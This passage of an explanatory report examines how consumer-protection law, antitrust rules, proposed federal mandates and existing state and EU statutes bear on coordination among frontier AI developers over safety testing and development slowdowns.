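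The same law could apply to AI safety. If a signatory of the Accord announced that it had hired an independent auditor when it hadn't, the FTC would have a plain false statement to examine, even though the Accord itself creates no legal duty. The agency would also bear the cost of the case, so no competitor would have to pay for the punishment alone. (A competitor can sue over false advertising too, but it has to show that the advertising harmed its business.)

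The FTC is much less useful against a company that cuts its testing quietly. Somebody has to discover the cut, and the agency would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A first case often ends with an order to change the company's conduct, and the large fines come only if the company violates that order. In 2021, the Supreme Court also limited the FTC's power to recover money for consumers.

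The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case yet against a frontier developer for breaking its safety framework, though it can investigate for a long time before it does. The prospect of such a case may also make companies promise less, because their lawyers will notice that "We will test every model for twelve weeks" is easier to enforce than "we expect to test our models thoroughly".

### When joint punishment breaks antitrust law

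Developers could punish a careless rival more effectively if they acted together, but the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning they won't consider whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

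| Joint action by developers | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Sharing technical warnings about attacks and model weaknesses | Usually lawful if they leave out prices, plans and other sensitive business information |
| Testing one another's models | Probably the rule of reason |
| Writing a common safety standard | Usually the rule of reason, with more risk if the standard shuts out competitors |
| Agreeing on release dates or the pace of development | High risk, because it can look like an agreement to restrict output |
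| Refusing together to supply a careless rival | High risk, because it can look like a boycott |

Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it was right to discourage competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city of Washington raised their pay, although the lawyers said better pay would improve their clients' defence.

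The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could classify an agreement to slow AI development as a "naked" restriction on output, and that a safety justification would then probably not save it. The firm says a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each company set its own timetable.

A company may still slow down by itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. It is less clear whether a company may publicly promise to slow down if its rivals do the same. The FTC has treated an invitation to collude as a violation even when nobody accepted it, though those cases mostly involved prices. A minimum participation rule, under which a promise takes effect once enough companies have signed, would be riskier still because it would be an agreement between competitors.

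### The argument over an exemption

Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that legal uncertainty can prevent useful cooperation even when a court would eventually allow it. He made the case at greater length in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). His best example of possible harm is an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. It covered only models that were already public, and he suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. A wish to protect trade secrets would also explain the limit.

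Felstead proposes changing two existing laws:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research by guaranteeing the rule of reason and limiting plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a joint pause. Congress could add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.
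- Congress exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law in 2015. It could extend that exemption to risks from frontier models.

If a joint pause cost customers $500 million, they could normally sue for $1.5 billion. Protection under the research law would reduce the claim to $500 million, which might still discourage a company's directors from joining the pause.

Officials from both parties have doubted that companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls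 the request for an exemption "a ruse".

Ferguson's worry makes more sense for some agreements than for others. If the leading companies only agreed to slow down, customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more, but smaller rivals would have time to catch up, so the leaders would not be protected from newcomers. They would be protected if the exempt group could also set requirements that newcomers had to meet before competing with it.

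Many antitrust experts prefer official guidance, which is easier to change than a law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them, for its report *AI & Antitrust* (2026), about an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate releases. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes the experts without naming them, so readers can't check whether any work for the companies involved.

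The Justice Department can give guidance by reviewing a particular proposal and saying whether it would object. The department and the FTC could also replace their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against that withdrawal, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

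In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had requested a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This weakens the claim that antitrust law was the main obstacle to cooperation, although a company may hesitate to show its plans to a prosecutor. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by early October companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Neither an exemption nor new guidance appears to have followed by early December.

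Guidance would probably be enough for shared warnings and joint tests, but it would be a poor basis for a joint slowdown. It describes what federal agencies will do but doesn't bind courts, so customers or a state attorney general could still sue.

A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid most of this difficulty, since companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. Competitors can also lobby for such a law together, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government.

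### Amodei's case for a legal mandate

Amodei made that argument for legislation on 30 November 2026, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He offers five principles as an early outline of a law, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises what each would require.

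| Principle | What developers would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess an advanced model before training it or using it internally | A company can write a report that meets the rules but reveals little |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to independent tests, with a government power to block unsafe ones | The government needs enough experts to keep up with releases |
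| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Companies want to protect their trade secrets |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors | Somebody has to decide which work counts |
| Pacing the frontier | Meet safety thresholds before making models more advanced | Nobody has agreed on the thresholds |

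Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a proposed waiting period four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic now imposes on itself, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic will hold back only as far as it is prepared to lose ground to rivals, and a rule that applied to all developers would reduce that loss. In Gan's model, any developer would need a far larger reduction in danger to delay alone than to accept a delay that bound them all.

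A mandate alone doesn't ensure compliance. thezvi supports requiring risk reports but doubts that a law could define them in a way that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game them too if they chose. He also points out that the major laboratories already test their models, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found two weaknesses in a proposed framework that would have required every developer to submit its model to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI couldn't have blocked a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could have gone ahead. Under rules like these, a developer benefits when the testing agency is short of staff. Amodei's proposed power to block models would fix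 the first weakness but not the second.

The government has already forced a developer to withdraw models without a new law. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls on national security grounds, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). Officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), the order formally covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic blocked everyone because it couldn't check its users' citizenship, and it says it had about 90 minutes' warning.

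A government that can do this can make a very strong threat against a developer that falls short. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no clear way to get the order lifted, so other developers learned little about what they should do differently. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency that enforces rules on safety testing and disclosure.

### Who would bear the cost

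David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but he thinks they are unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 20 percent at one with $100 million. The smaller company might give up or sell itself to the larger one.

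How many small companies would face that cost depends on whom the law covers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Leading models now use about 100 times as many, or 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). As chips get cheaper, more startups will exceed a fixed threshold. A threshold set at, say, a tenth of the largest training run would rise as that run grew, but a regulator would have to know how large it was.

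Congress could also exempt companies with low revenue. If the minimum were $500 million, the $20 million cost would be at most 4 percent of any covered company's revenue. But a small company can still be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry particularly about models that anyone can download and modify. Protection against theft is a weakest-link good, so exempting the least careful company could defeat the purpose of the law if that company's model is capable enough to matter.

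Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects for almost the opposite reason to Sacks. He says rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write them and keep others out. Other critics want to go much further than Amodei. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

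None of these proposals had become federal law by early December. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says the Democrats' midterm victories made safety legislation more likely. Freedom Bunker, relaying Reuters, reports that senators from both parties had been negotiating a power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court.

### Duties already in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act goes further than the voluntary agreements by legally requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Breaking a published promise can therefore be illegal in California even if no customer was misled.

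| Law | Developers with the main duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's act, in force since January 2026 | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ calculations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents, generally within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
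| The EU's AI Act, with duties since August 2025 and fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU, which normally includes any trained on more than 10²⁵ calculations | Test models; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the model | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws cover the largest American developers, since all of them do business in California or sell in Europe. But California lets a company choose much of what its framework promises, so a company can promise little and still comply. Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document for the state, which suggests that companies have an incentive to do this. The European duties are harder to avoid this way because they require a developer to reduce serious risks, whatever it has promised.

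The penalties also differ greatly in size. Even if California were certain to catch a violation, a $1 million fine would deter only shortcuts that saved less than $1 million. The European fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue could reach $600 million. A one in four chance of that fine would have an expected cost of $150 million, enough to deter the company from skipping a month's delay to save $100 million. But the European Commission would have to be willing to impose a fine close to the maximum, and it has had the power to do so for only a few months.

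None of the three laws imposes a waiting period like Amodei's or requires a government to approve every frontier model before release. A developer can therefore obey all three and still release a model sooner than a more cautious rival would.

### Developers in other countries

European law applies to models sold in the EU wherever their developers are based, so a company that moved its headquarters would still be bound by it unless it gave up its European customers. Felstead notes in a 2025 paper that these duties raise safety practices in a coordinated way, which a voluntary coalition struggles to do.

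A law tied to sales has much less effect on a model that a foreign developer uses only internally. Similarly, an American speed limit on self-improvement could bind Anthropic and Google but not a Chinese laboratory training models in China. Part of Amodei's answer is to restrict what foreign laboratories can buy. He supports three bills that would tighten export controls, including through closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. The Business Times reports that lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it might make sense for domestic regulation to come before an international agreement.

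The earlier example of six developers shows what a national law could achieve. When one developer delays for a month, it costs that developer $100 million and saves each of the six, including itself, $30 million. If four are American and a law makes them all delay, each of the four gains a net $20 million, while the two abroad gain $120 million each without delaying. The law stops the American developers from free-riding, but not the foreign ones.

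Now suppose each foreign developer also takes $15 million of sales from each American one. The Americans lose $10 million each, or $40 million in total, and will probably lobby against the law. The six developers together still gain $320 million, but a government that considered only its own companies' profits would reject the law. It should pass the law if the lower risk of disaster is worth more than $40 million to everyone else in the country.
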